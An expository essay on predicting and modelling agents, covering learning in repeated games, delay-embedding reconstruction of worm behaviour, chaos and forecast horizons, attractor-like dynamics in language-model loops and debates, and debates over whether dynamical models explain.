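His prediction is very unlikely to be exactly 0.375. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories of the game, so with given starting beliefs and a given way of learning, he could have reached at most about that many different predictions. The tipping point depends on his tastes and could have been anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that it equals one of those predictions is zero. The same is true in every later round. So neither player ever has a reason to choose at random, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

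This version of the argument, which builds on work by the economist James Jordan, assumes that the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players, who might, for example, accept a loss now to influence what the other does later. If both players predicted well for long enough, neither could expect to win much more than they lost, because one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. Each would exploit any predictable choice the other made, so both would have to choose at random for many rounds in a row. For almost all preferences, they would never be indifferent between their options for that long.

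The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is nearly the other's loss and both players randomize over all their options in every equilibrium. The players must also be slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs. For almost all payoffs, at least one player's prediction errors do not converge to zero, however the players learn from the moves they see. The errors are substantial in some positive fraction of rounds, but the theorem doesn't establish how large that fraction is.

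An outside observer may predict the players better than they predict each other. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour can be regular even when neither can predict the other. In matching pennies, for example, a player using a learning rule called fictitious play assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past, and picks the best response. When both players do this, their long-run frequencies settle at the equilibrium, and someone who only watches could predict those frequencies well. But if she started betting against the players, they would have a reason to respond to her predictions too.

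### When players can learn to predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) reports a more hopeful result. It considers players who know their own payoffs, begin with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, the players learn to predict the game accurately and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

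Giving the truth even a small initial probability can be enough to learn it, because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Ben is almost sure that Ann chooses her moves by tossing a fair coin, and gives only a one-in-a-million chance to the fixed pattern she is really following. Each of her moves is certain under the pattern and has a probability of one half under the coin theory, so each move doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. After 20 rounds the two theories are about equally likely, and after 30 the pattern is about a thousand times as likely.

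Making sure that the list includes the true strategy at all is harder. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simple case where the true strategy is on the list. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's true strategy is on the other's list. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list.

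Matching pennies has the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Each then has a definite best choice in nearly every round, which changes as their estimates change. Since neither is actually tossing a coin, neither considers the other's real strategy possible. The economist John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that avoids the problem.

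Leike and colleagues found a very large set of strategies that does avoid it. The set includes every strategy that a computer program can carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. To handle programs that try to predict each other, they let every program consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one, so any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely.

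No ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can get closer and closer to one, but it can't compute how close it is.

Even if players give some probability to their opponents' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"), they can fail to learn if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always chooses heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds. She could win them all by always choosing heads, and her opponent could win them all by learning her pattern and choosing the opposite. Neither departs from the routine, because each began with a strong belief that doing so would probably mean never winning again.

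A method called Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making players experiment. Each player picks a theory about the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 100%. But the players generally don't learn what the others would do in situations that never come up, so their predictions could still fail in new situations.

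*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fixes gaps in the 2016 work. It proves that ordinary Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle will eventually approach an equilibrium in a known repeated game, without Thompson sampling. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because their argument depends on payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, so exact indifference has zero probability. Wyeth and colleagues don't allow payoffs to vary this way, and their oracle can shift the players' beliefs just enough to make two options exactly equal in value, which gives the players a reason to choose at random.

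Another way to avoid the problem is to require slightly less than perfect rationality. The players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* hold a theory about each other, test it against recent moves and replace it if it fails. They accept any strategy that is close to the best response. If Ben thought that Ann would choose heads with probability 0.37, his two options would differ in value by only 0.04, so he could choose at random if he didn't mind losing that much.

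Almost-rational play is a modest assumption, since few real agents would notice such a small difference. A shared oracle is much harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that it can be justified in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An observer would have little reason to expect to share an oracle with an unfamiliar agent.

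## Reconstructing an agent's dynamics from its behaviour

An observer can also model an agent as a physical system, like a pendulum, without assuming that it believes, wants or reasons about anything. This approach suits animals such as worms, because their movements are easy to film and their beliefs are hard to guess.

### States, attractors and coupling

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, a set of times, and a law that gives later states from the present one. The state of a pendulum is its angle and its velocity. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right. Finite-state machines are dynamical systems too, with each input counting as one step in time. The law may also give probabilities for the next state instead of a single outcome.

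A system's trajectory is the path it takes through its states. An attractor is a state or pattern that the system settles into from many starting points, and those starting points make up the attractor's basin. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging still, so its attractor is a single state, called a fixed point. A pendulum clock replaces the energy lost to friction, and it settles into the same regular swing whether the first push is gentle or slightly harder. Its attractor is a repeating loop of states, called a limit cycle. On a chaotic attractor, the system stays within certain bounds but never repeats itself.

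Two systems are coupled if the state of each affects how the other changes. The robots that failed to form a convoy for Dawson's student were coupled. Agents are normally coupled to their surroundings as well, as Braitenberg's vehicles are through their sensors and wheels. An observer who studies only the agent may therefore miss behaviour that comes from the interaction between the two.

### Using history in place of hidden variables

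A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed. Two photographs taken a tenth of a second apart show both, because the speed can be worked out from the change in angle. An observer who can measure only the angle can therefore use "angle now and angle a moment ago" as the state. This is called delay embedding. In general, she takes *m* readings of some quantity *y*, separated by a fixed delay *τ*, and treats the whole list as one point:

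[*y*(*t*), *y*(*t* − *τ*), …, *y*(*t* − (*m* − 1)*τ*)]

The mathematician Floris Takens proved that such lists can stand in for the complete state. In the version given in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), if a system is deterministic and its states form a smooth space of *d* dimensions, then 2*d* + 1 readings of almost any smoothly varying quantity are enough to give every state its own list. For a pendulum, *d* is 2, so five readings are enough, although two will often do.

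A loop of string shows why the theorem requires more than *d* readings. The string is one-dimensional, but if someone drops it on a table it may cross itself, and a small nudge will usually move the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions, which is 2*d* + 1 when *d* is 1, a small nudge is enough to separate the strands. At a crossing, two different states have the same list of readings, so the observer can't tell which state the agent is in, and what happens next depends on that state.

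The exceptions to "almost any" quantity include some natural choices. If the observer measures the pendulum's height instead of its angle, a swing to the left and its mirror image to the right give the same readings, so the observer can't tell them apart however long the history. Reconstruction also fails if the delay equals the time of one full swing, because every reading in the list is then the same.

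Mathematicians have extended the theorem to chaotic attractors and to systems driven from outside, according to *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016). Noise is a more serious problem with real data, and *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (Yap, Eftekhari and Wakin, 2014) points out that the theorem ignores it. The theorem guarantees that different states have different lists, but two lists may be so similar that a small measurement error makes one look like the other. People often use more readings than the theorem's minimum.

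The reconstruction also doesn't identify the hidden variables. A list of past angles substitutes for the pendulum's speed, but someone could use the list successfully without ever knowing about speed.

### A model of a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that biologists have studied intensively. Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales*, used delay embedding to model how it crawls. Their data were films of 12 worms on plates without food, each lasting 35 minutes at 16 frames a second, or 33,600 frames per worm. They built the model in four steps:

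1. **Posture.** They traced the worm's centreline in each frame and described its bends as a mixture of five standard shapes, called eigenworms. Each frame became five numbers. Five is enough because worms use a limited range of postures. In earlier films, four such shapes captured more than 95% of the variation (*Resolving coiled shapes reveals new reorientation behaviors in C. elegans* describes the method).
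2. **History.** One posture doesn't show whether a worm is crawling forwards or backwards. So they joined consecutive frames into one list, and lengthened the list until doing so no longer made the next step easier to predict. The gain levelled off at about half a second. They settled on 11 frames, which gives a list of 55 numbers covering about 0.7 seconds.
3. **Microstates.** They sorted the roughly 400,000 lists from all the worms into 1,000 groups of similar ones. More groups would have kept more detail, but there wasn't enough data to estimate how a worm moved among them.
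4. **Transitions.** For each worm, they counted how often each microstate led to each of the others 0.75 seconds later. This transition matrix has a million cells, but only about 10,000 aren't zero, because a worm can reach only about ten other microstates in that time.

Each simulation started from a real worm's first microstate, chose each next one at random using that worm's matrix, and filled in the postures from recorded sequences. A model of the drag on the worm's body turned the postures into a path across the plate. The model's one adjustable number, the ratio of sideways to lengthwise drag, was fitted to the real tracks.

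The simulated postures were almost indistinguishable from real ones, and reversals and turns happened about as often as in the films. Real worms alternate between fairly straight "runs" and "pirouettes", which are bursts of reversals and sharp turns, and the simulated worms switched between the two at similar rates. They also spread across the plate at a similar speed, travelling nearly straight at first and then, after 10 to 100 seconds, wandering like a random walk.

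The comparison tested each simulated worm against the worm that had supplied its matrix, so agreement over a single step of 0.75 seconds is not surprising. Agreement over 100 seconds is better evidence, because that takes more than 130 steps, and errors should have built up if the next step depended heavily on anything older than the 0.7 seconds in the list. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would predict a thirteenth worm. Each worm supplied 33,600 frames spread over 1,000 microstates, which is only about 34 examples per microstate, many from overlapping moments, so the individual probabilities in its matrix are rough.

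Costa and colleagues looked for groups of microstates that lead to one another more often than to other microstates. The main division fell between runs and pirouettes, although the researchers had not put these categories into the model and the model had no information about where the worm was. Dividing the groups further gave seven kinds of movement, including four kinds of run.

The researchers could then keep a simulated worm in a single kind of movement for ten minutes, which is impossible with a live one. Pirouettes and slow runs were best for finding food nearby, and fast runs for finding it further away. The real worms divided their time among the seven kinds of movement roughly in proportion to how well each would find food in a large patch. The researchers supplied the idea that the worms were looking for food, since nothing in the matrix refers to food.

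In the films, a worm gradually makes fewer pirouettes after it leaves food, but the model misses this change because its matrix gives the same probabilities in the last minute as in the first. A list of postures covering 0.7 seconds can reveal a hidden variable that affects the next second's movement, but not one that drifts over half an hour. The model also doesn't include neurons or muscles.

Describing an agent in a different environment may require a different state space. According to *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics*, analyses use seven dimensions to describe the movement of worms searching for food, but six more appear when there are bacteria on the plate for them to eat. An observer who had perfectly reconstructed the seven-dimensional system would have no data on the other six dimensions.

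### How far ahead an observer can predict

As with Braitenberg's chaotic vehicle, nearby trajectories can drift apart, which limits long-range forecasts even when the observer knows the law. In a chaotic system they separate exponentially. If her initial error in measuring the state is *δ*₀, then while it remains small its size after time *t* is about

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ e^(*λt*)

where *λ* is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If the observer can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is useful until

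*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*₀)

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 per second and she can tolerate an error 100 times her initial error. The horizon is then ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 seconds. A camera ten times as accurate would add only ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 seconds, and one a million times as accurate would add less than half a minute.

These are realistic figures for a worm. Tzepos and Magnes (2026), in *Examining the evolution of phase-space elements for C.elegans locomotion*, shone a laser at swimming worms and recorded the brightness at one point in the resulting pattern 1,100 times a second. They reconstructed a state from these measurements by delay embedding and estimated the exponents. Over nine recordings, the largest exponent averaged 0.86 per second and ranged from 0.49 to 1.28. An error would grow a hundredfold in 9.4 seconds at the lowest rate and 3.6 seconds at the highest. For crawling worms,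 Kawano, Soroka and Stephens (2026), in *Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties*, obtained 0.79 by a different method, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.96. An earlier study had given 0.66.

Such estimates are easy to get wrong. If the observer uses more dimensions than the system has, the calculation produces extra exponents that are artefacts of the method. Tzepos and Magnes know of no reliable way to identify these, so they looked for values that stayed steady as they changed the number of dimensions. They also assumed that the worm follows a deterministic law. Random disturbances would also drive similar states apart, so a positive exponent proves chaos only if something else rules out randomness.

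The exponent is also an average. In *Adaptive, locally-linear models of complex dynamics*, Costa, Ahamed and Stephens (2018) fitted a separate linear model to each short stretch of a worm's movement, typically about a second long. Small disturbances would die away in some stretches and grow in others. The worms were usually close to the boundary between the two and crossed it often, for instance when they began to reverse. So a forecast made at one moment may stay accurate for longer than one made a few seconds later.

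### Exact paths and long-run statistics

Chaos limits forecasts of a particular path much more than forecasts of averages. A standard example is the logistic map, which starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step, so small errors double at each step on average. If the observer knows *x* to one part in a million, she can no longer predict its value after about 20 steps. But for almost every starting value, *x* spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, so she can give a 20% chance of finding it there at the millionth step as confidently as at the hundredth.

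The simulated worms are useful in the same way. They show how often a worm turns in half an hour, but nobody could use them to predict whether a particular worm will be turning at a given moment.

A model that forecasts the next few steps well can still get the long-run averages wrong. Kawano and colleagues showed this with reservoir networks, which have fixed random connections and a trained output. Each network learns to predict the next value from real data, then runs on its own predictions. On the logistic map, some networks forecast well for about 3/*λ*, where 1/*λ* is the time in which errors grow by a factor of e, but produced the wrong long-run distribution of values. Kawano and colleagues therefore chose their networks by how well they reproduced the distribution. They compare short-term prediction to forecasting weather, and reproducing the distribution to forecasting climate.

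Their networks also illustrate Takens' point about history. On a system with two variables, a network with no memory did well when it received both variables but failed to reproduce the distribution when it received only one. Given the same single variable, networks whose internal connections carried information forward succeeded.

Long-run statistics are predictable only as long as the law governing the agent's behaviour stays the same. For the worms it changes. Their rate of pirouettes slowly falls, so an average taken over the first ten minutes would be too high for the last ten.

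### Language models in loops and conversations

Feeding a language model's output back to it as its next input creates a dynamical system. Its states are texts, each round is one time step, and its law is the model together with its instructions. The law is usually probabilistic, because the model picks its words partly at random.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two agentic loops for 50 rounds each. Both used the same small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and began with the same sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one loop, Tacheny instructed the model to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. In the other, he instructed it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

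Tacheny compared the sentences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. (These are unrelated to delay embedding.) He rescaled the similarity scores to match human judgements, with 1 for identical meaning.

| | Rewriting | Negating |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
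| similarity to the first sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| stable clusters | yes | none |

The rewriting loop settled, but the negating loop was still wandering when the run ended. The number of clusters the rewriting loop visited depends on how similar two sentences must be to be grouped together. A strict threshold gives five clusters, a medium one gives two, and a loose one puts the whole run in a single cluster. Tacheny concludes that the instruction controls whether a loop settles. His experiment shows that it can, but he tested only one model and one sentence.

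Conversations between models are coupled systems, since each model's reply becomes part of the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Each debate paired a model with either a copy of itself or a different model. They converted each reply to an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result would reflect the model more than the topic.

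When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started in similar regions and moved towards regions that differed from model to model. Ko and Geiping repeated some of these conversations with new random choices, and the repeats went to regions similar to the originals. The conversations still differed by model when the copies had no side to defend. This is good evidence that the model affects where a conversation ends up.

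The evidence that the regions are distinct is weaker. Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the first model's replies. The ratios ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat anything above 1 as a sign of separation. But the ratio can't be less than 1, because the average squared distance already includes the spread of both groups. Two groups with equal spread that coincided exactly would score 2. They also report a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. It was 0.07 when they grouped the final replies by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. So the replies cluster more by model than by topic, but the models' regions overlap.

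An attractor should also draw different starting points together. Ko and Geiping checked whether replies on different topics became more alike between the first turn and the last. The replies became more alike for three models and less alike for five. The five include Claude Opus, an eighth model whose conversations lasted only ten turns. Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like" and say they use the term by analogy, which seems right.

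Two models' final replies were usually closer together when they had debated each other than when each had debated itself, by 23.6% on average. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. The influence was often unequal. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended alone and 1 means it moves as far as its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Some of this influence is easy to see in the text. For example, Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

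### Is similarity a good enough state?

A state should contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the rewriting loop, the observer can see such a state directly. The model receives only its instruction and the current sentence, so the exact words of that sentence determine the probabilities for the next one. An embedding keeps the general meaning of the words but loses much of the rest.

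The loss can change which attractor the observer sees. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds and compared the results by counting the character changes needed to turn one into another. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate alternated between "safeguard" and "protection" to describe the filibuster. The results for six of the models paraphrasing English ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means an exact repeat every two rounds. The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between different models or instructions from round to round.

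Tacheny's rewriting loop showed no such alternation, perhaps because the two experiments used different models and settings. But two paraphrases with the same meaning have nearly the same embedding, so a loop that alternates between them forever would look like a fixed point if we compare meanings and a limit cycle if we compare the exact wording. Tacheny says he doesn't claim that the embeddings are the true state space.

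Conversations lose more information because each reply depends on the whole transcript and the speaker's private instructions, most of which an embedding of the latest reply leaves out. The transcript gets longer with every turn, so a conversation can return to an earlier style or theme but never to exactly the same state. Ko and Geiping also asked the models after each turn how far they agreed with statements about the topic. Two copies of Grok on opposite sides of a debate began to write replies with similar embeddings but continued to disagree, so an observer who knew only the embeddings could have wrongly concluded that they had compromised.

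The worm study suggests testing whether a proposed state is complete by adding history and seeing whether predictions improve. If the last three replies predict the next one better than the last reply alone does, the last reply isn't a complete state. An incomplete state may still be enough for some purposes. Similarity of meaning was enough to tell a loop that settles from one that wanders, but an observer who wants to know which side Grok will take also has to track its opinions.

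## Whether a dynamical description explains

The worm model gives the odds of each next movement but contains no neurons or muscles, so it may describe how the worm crawls without explaining why. Some philosophers think this is the right kind of description for minds. In the 1990s, Tim van Gelder argued that people and animals are better understood as sets of quantities that change together over time than as computers that manipulate symbols. He called this the dynamical hypothesis.

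Even computers are dynamical systems in the broad sense, so van Gelder needed a narrower definition. In his sense, a system is dynamical if its behaviour depends on amounts. How fast a pendulum swings back depends on how far it is from the vertical. The symbols A and B on a computer's tape are different, but there is no amount by which they differ.

### The steam-engine governor

Van Gelder's main example is a device for controlling steam engines. An engine drove machinery through a flywheel, which had to turn at a constant speed although the load and the boiler pressure kept changing. A valve called the throttle controlled the flow of steam. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out van Gelder's comparison of two ways to work the throttle. A computational governor would repeat these steps:

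1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the throttle.
4. Move the throttle and start again.

James Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage closes the throttle. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the throttle opens.

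Write *θ* for the angle between the arms and the spindle, *ω* for the engine's speed, *n* for the gearing, *l* for the length of the arms, *g* for gravity and *r* for friction. Then

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third slows them. At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, given by cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they settle at 48° when the spindle turns 67 times a minute and at 59° when it turns 76 times. The angle sets the throttle, which affects the engine's speed, so the governor and the engine are coupled.

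Van Gelder gives two reasons why the angle of the governor's arms doesn't represent the engine's speed. First, the angle controls the speed as well as responding to it. Second, the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. If the load suddenly drops, which is when the governor is most needed, the engine speeds up before the arms have had time to rise.

Neither reason is very strong. The speed reading in a computational governor also affects the speed, through the throttle. A thermometer takes time to catch up with a fever, but it still shows the patient's temperature. Van Gelder's point about steps is stronger. Wheeler notes that even a much simpler computational governor would have to measure, compute and act in turn, while Watt's does everything at once. So a device can control something well without computing in this sense, though nobody claims that the governor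 thinks.

The governor's equations also leave open whether it represents anything. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri and colleagues, 2020) redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts its inputs and acts to reduce its prediction errors. The governor then looks like a device that makes predictions about a steam engine, although its spindle, arms and balls are unchanged.

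### Beer's evolved agent

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer applied the dynamical approach to a task closer to perception. He analysed a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. The agent is a disc 30 units wide that can slide left and right while objects fall towards it. The circles are also 30 units wide, and the diamonds are about 42.

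The agent senses distance along seven rays, which fan out over 30 degrees. Each ray feeds one sensory neuron, and the signal is stronger when the object is closer. The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. That makes 14 neurons. The state *s* of each follows an equation of this form:

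*τ* d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + weighted sum of the outputs of connected neurons + input from its ray, if it has one

The time constant *τ* sets how slowly the neuron responds. If a neuron has no connection to itself and its inputs suddenly change to new fixed values, it covers 63% of the distance to its new level in time *τ*.

An evolutionary program, rather than a person, set the weights by repeatedly testing networks on 24 falling objects and varying the better ones. A network scored higher for ending close to a circle or far from a diamond. After 80 generations, the best network averaged 99.83% on those 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. These percentages are average position scores, not the share of objects it handled correctly.

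The agent first centres itself under an object and then moves back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent stops in the middle. Under a diamond, it soon moves well away. Beer thinks this scanning makes small differences easier to detect, because the agent's seven rays at first give almost the same readings for circles and diamonds.

Some of Beer's experiments would have worked just as well on a closed agent. A diamond is a circle with four added corners, three of which the agent can see as the object falls. Beer tried all eight combinations of these three. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width. Ellipses, wedges and a plain horizontal line gave similar results. The agent caught objects narrower than about 33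 units and avoided most wider ones, but it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, for no obvious reason.

Beer then tested when the agent decides by swapping a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, as it fell. The agent went back and forth between being committed to a response and being open to change. If it had decided at a single moment, no later swap would have changed its response. Beer concludes that the agent makes no stable decision until it has almost finished catching or avoiding the object.

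He also held objects still at different heights. At one very close distance, the agent centred itself under the diamond and avoided the circle, the opposite of what it normally does. Its ability to tell the two shapes apart therefore depends on the object falling as well as on the network.

### Three levels of analysis

Beer first studied the whole system, which has 16 changing quantities: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Nobody can draw a 16-dimensional path, so he tried plotting various combinations and found a revealing one that used the two positions and the output of one interneuron.

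In this picture, the 24 test trials formed two bundles of paths, split mostly by the side on which the object started. The bundles crossed each time the agent scanned past the object. With a circle, they crossed three times and then merged at the midline, where the agent stopped. As Beer made the object wider, the paths began to miss this meeting point and the agent avoided the object. At a width of about 40 units, the bundles merged at their third crossing instead, which explains the unexpected catches.

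If this was right, the bundles should merge at the second crossing for even wider objects, and at the first crossing for objects wider still. Beer tested diamonds wider than any the agent had encountered during its evolution. The agent caught some that were between about 48 and 54 units wide and began catching them again at about 59, as he had predicted.

The bundles show a pattern but not what produces it, so Beer next separated the agent from its environment. He imagined freezing an object at one point in the agent's view and calculated the speed the agent would eventually settle into. He repeated this for every point and got a map with regions where the agent would move towards the object, regions where it would move away, and a central region where it would stop.

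The agent never has time to settle, because the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond. The neurons' delay carries the agent past the middle and produces the scanning. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling the objects apart. In a normal trial with a circle, the agent is moving slowly enough when the circle enters the stopping region that it comes to rest. A diamond is wider, and the larger avoidance regions around its stopping region push the agent away before it can stop. Beer could calculate from the angles of the rays how the stopping region grows with width, and so predict fairly accurately the widths at which the extra catches would begin.

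Finally, Beer looked at how the neurons produce this map. The central stopping region exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven. During the last scan of a circle, one interneuron silences another that has been moving the agent sideways. He predicted that if he cut this connection just as the circle entered the stopping region, the agent would keep going and avoid the circle, and it did.

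Beer had every equation, so his agent was hard to understand but open to inspection. An outsider could have discovered by experiment that width mattered and found the strange catches at 40 units, but could not have cut the connection or known that it existed. Even with full access, Beer needed most of a 35-page paper to analyze one agent, whose network has 14 neurons and mirror-image left and right halves. Seven of the 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90%, and Beer leaves open how many of them work the same way.

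### Looking for a circle detector

Beer found no circle detector or corner detector in the agent, though an engineer might have given it one part to recognise circles and another to decide what to do about them. He also found no combination of interneurons that stood for width. The interneurons were active several times during both circle and diamond trials. He argues that their activity matters because it affects what the agent does next and how it responds to later inputs, and that calling it a representation adds nothing. In his view, the network by itself doesn't distinguish circles from diamonds.

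The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, asks how this approach would explain an agent that does know the difference. A child playing the same task as a video game may move the wrong way, realise at once that it is a mistake, and be unable to stop. This conflict between what she knows and what her hand does can't happen in Beer's agent, because the same few neurons do everything. Its movements are the only evidence of what it has judged.

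Clark also objects that Beer counts a decision as made only when nothing can reverse it, whereas people often make a firm decision and then change their minds. Clark accepts that the body and the environment can be part of how someone thinks, but he worries that a model that treats every influence on behaviour alike will not distinguish influences that change what someone believes from those that merely make her hand slip. He expects researchers who study agents with real knowledge of shapes to find internal states that code for those shapes.

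Beer accepts that his task is easy in this respect, because the object is always in view, so nothing inside the agent has to stand in for it. He and Paul Williams later studied an agent that needed memory. It watched one object fall, then had to catch or avoid a second depending on which was larger. They analysed the agent with both dynamical systems theory and information theory.

Information theory measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

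information = uncertainty about the size − uncertainty about the size once the neuron's state is known

Suppose the first object is equally likely to be large or small, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a neuron is active after 90% of large objects and 10% of small ones, knowing whether it is active leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the neuron carries 0.53 bits of information about the object's size. Beer and Williams tracked such figures over time to find which neurons kept information about the first object's size until the second one arrived.

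The dynamical analysis showed how the agent used its state to choose. As before, they froze the sensory input at each moment and calculated where the neurons would settle. Early in the second object's fall, there was one attractor. Later there were two, and the paths that led to catching separated from those that led to avoiding. One neuron carried the most information about relative size at about the time these paths were furthest apart.

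The dynamical and informational accounts fit together, but neither is a simplified version of the other. A dynamical account can follow a single trial from start to finish, while an informational account has to compare many trials, because we can't infer an object's size from a neuron's activity until we know how often that neuron is active after objects of other sizes. A signal can also carry information that the agent doesn't use. The robot with cultured neurons, for example, ignored its total firing counts, although they carried plenty of information about obstacles.

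A dynamical analysis can even produce a description in discrete states. Beer, Phattanasri and Chiel studied agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, when the pairing could reverse without warning. In an agent with three neurons, the network's state just after each smell or reward fell into a few distinct clusters. Treating each cluster as one state gave a finite-state machine that switched between two routines, one for each pairing. The machine summarises only the agent's normal operation, but it makes van Gelder's choice between dynamics and computation look less stark.

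### Description and mechanism

A person who wags both index fingers slowly can move them in mirror image or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If she speeds up, the parallel pattern eventually breaks down and the fingers switch to the mirror pattern. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for *φ*, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*

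The mirror pattern is *φ* = 0° and the parallel pattern is *φ* = 180°. A small departure from 180° changes at a rate of (*a* − 4*b*) times its size, so it dies away if *b*/*a* is more than a quarter and grows if *b*/*a* is less. In the model, *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up, and the parallel pattern disappears when the ratio reaches a quarter. Small departures from 0° always die away.

The equation fits the behaviour well but has no terms for nerves or muscles. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model like this only redescribes the behaviour unless its elements plausibly correspond to those of the mechanism that produces it. They say the variables should stand for real parts, activities or properties, and the mathematical relations between them should stand for causal relations.

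Successful prediction doesn't answer this objection. Gervais (2015) points out in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science* that a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Van Gelder replied that astronomers explain planetary motion with equations of the same general kind. But the variables in those equations are the positions and speeds of actual planets, and the forces are real causes, so his example may well meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

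Defenders of dynamical models also say that these models support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened under different conditions. Gervais thinks this isn't enough, because a mechanist will ask why the counterfactuals are true. That seems too strict if an explanation only has to identify what would have changed the outcome. Turning a barometer's needle by hand won't bring on a storm, but slowing the fingers down does make the parallel pattern possible again, so the equation correctly identifies speed as something that makes a difference. It explains why the pattern breaks down when someone speeds up, although a doctor couldn't use it to predict what damage to a particular nerve would do.

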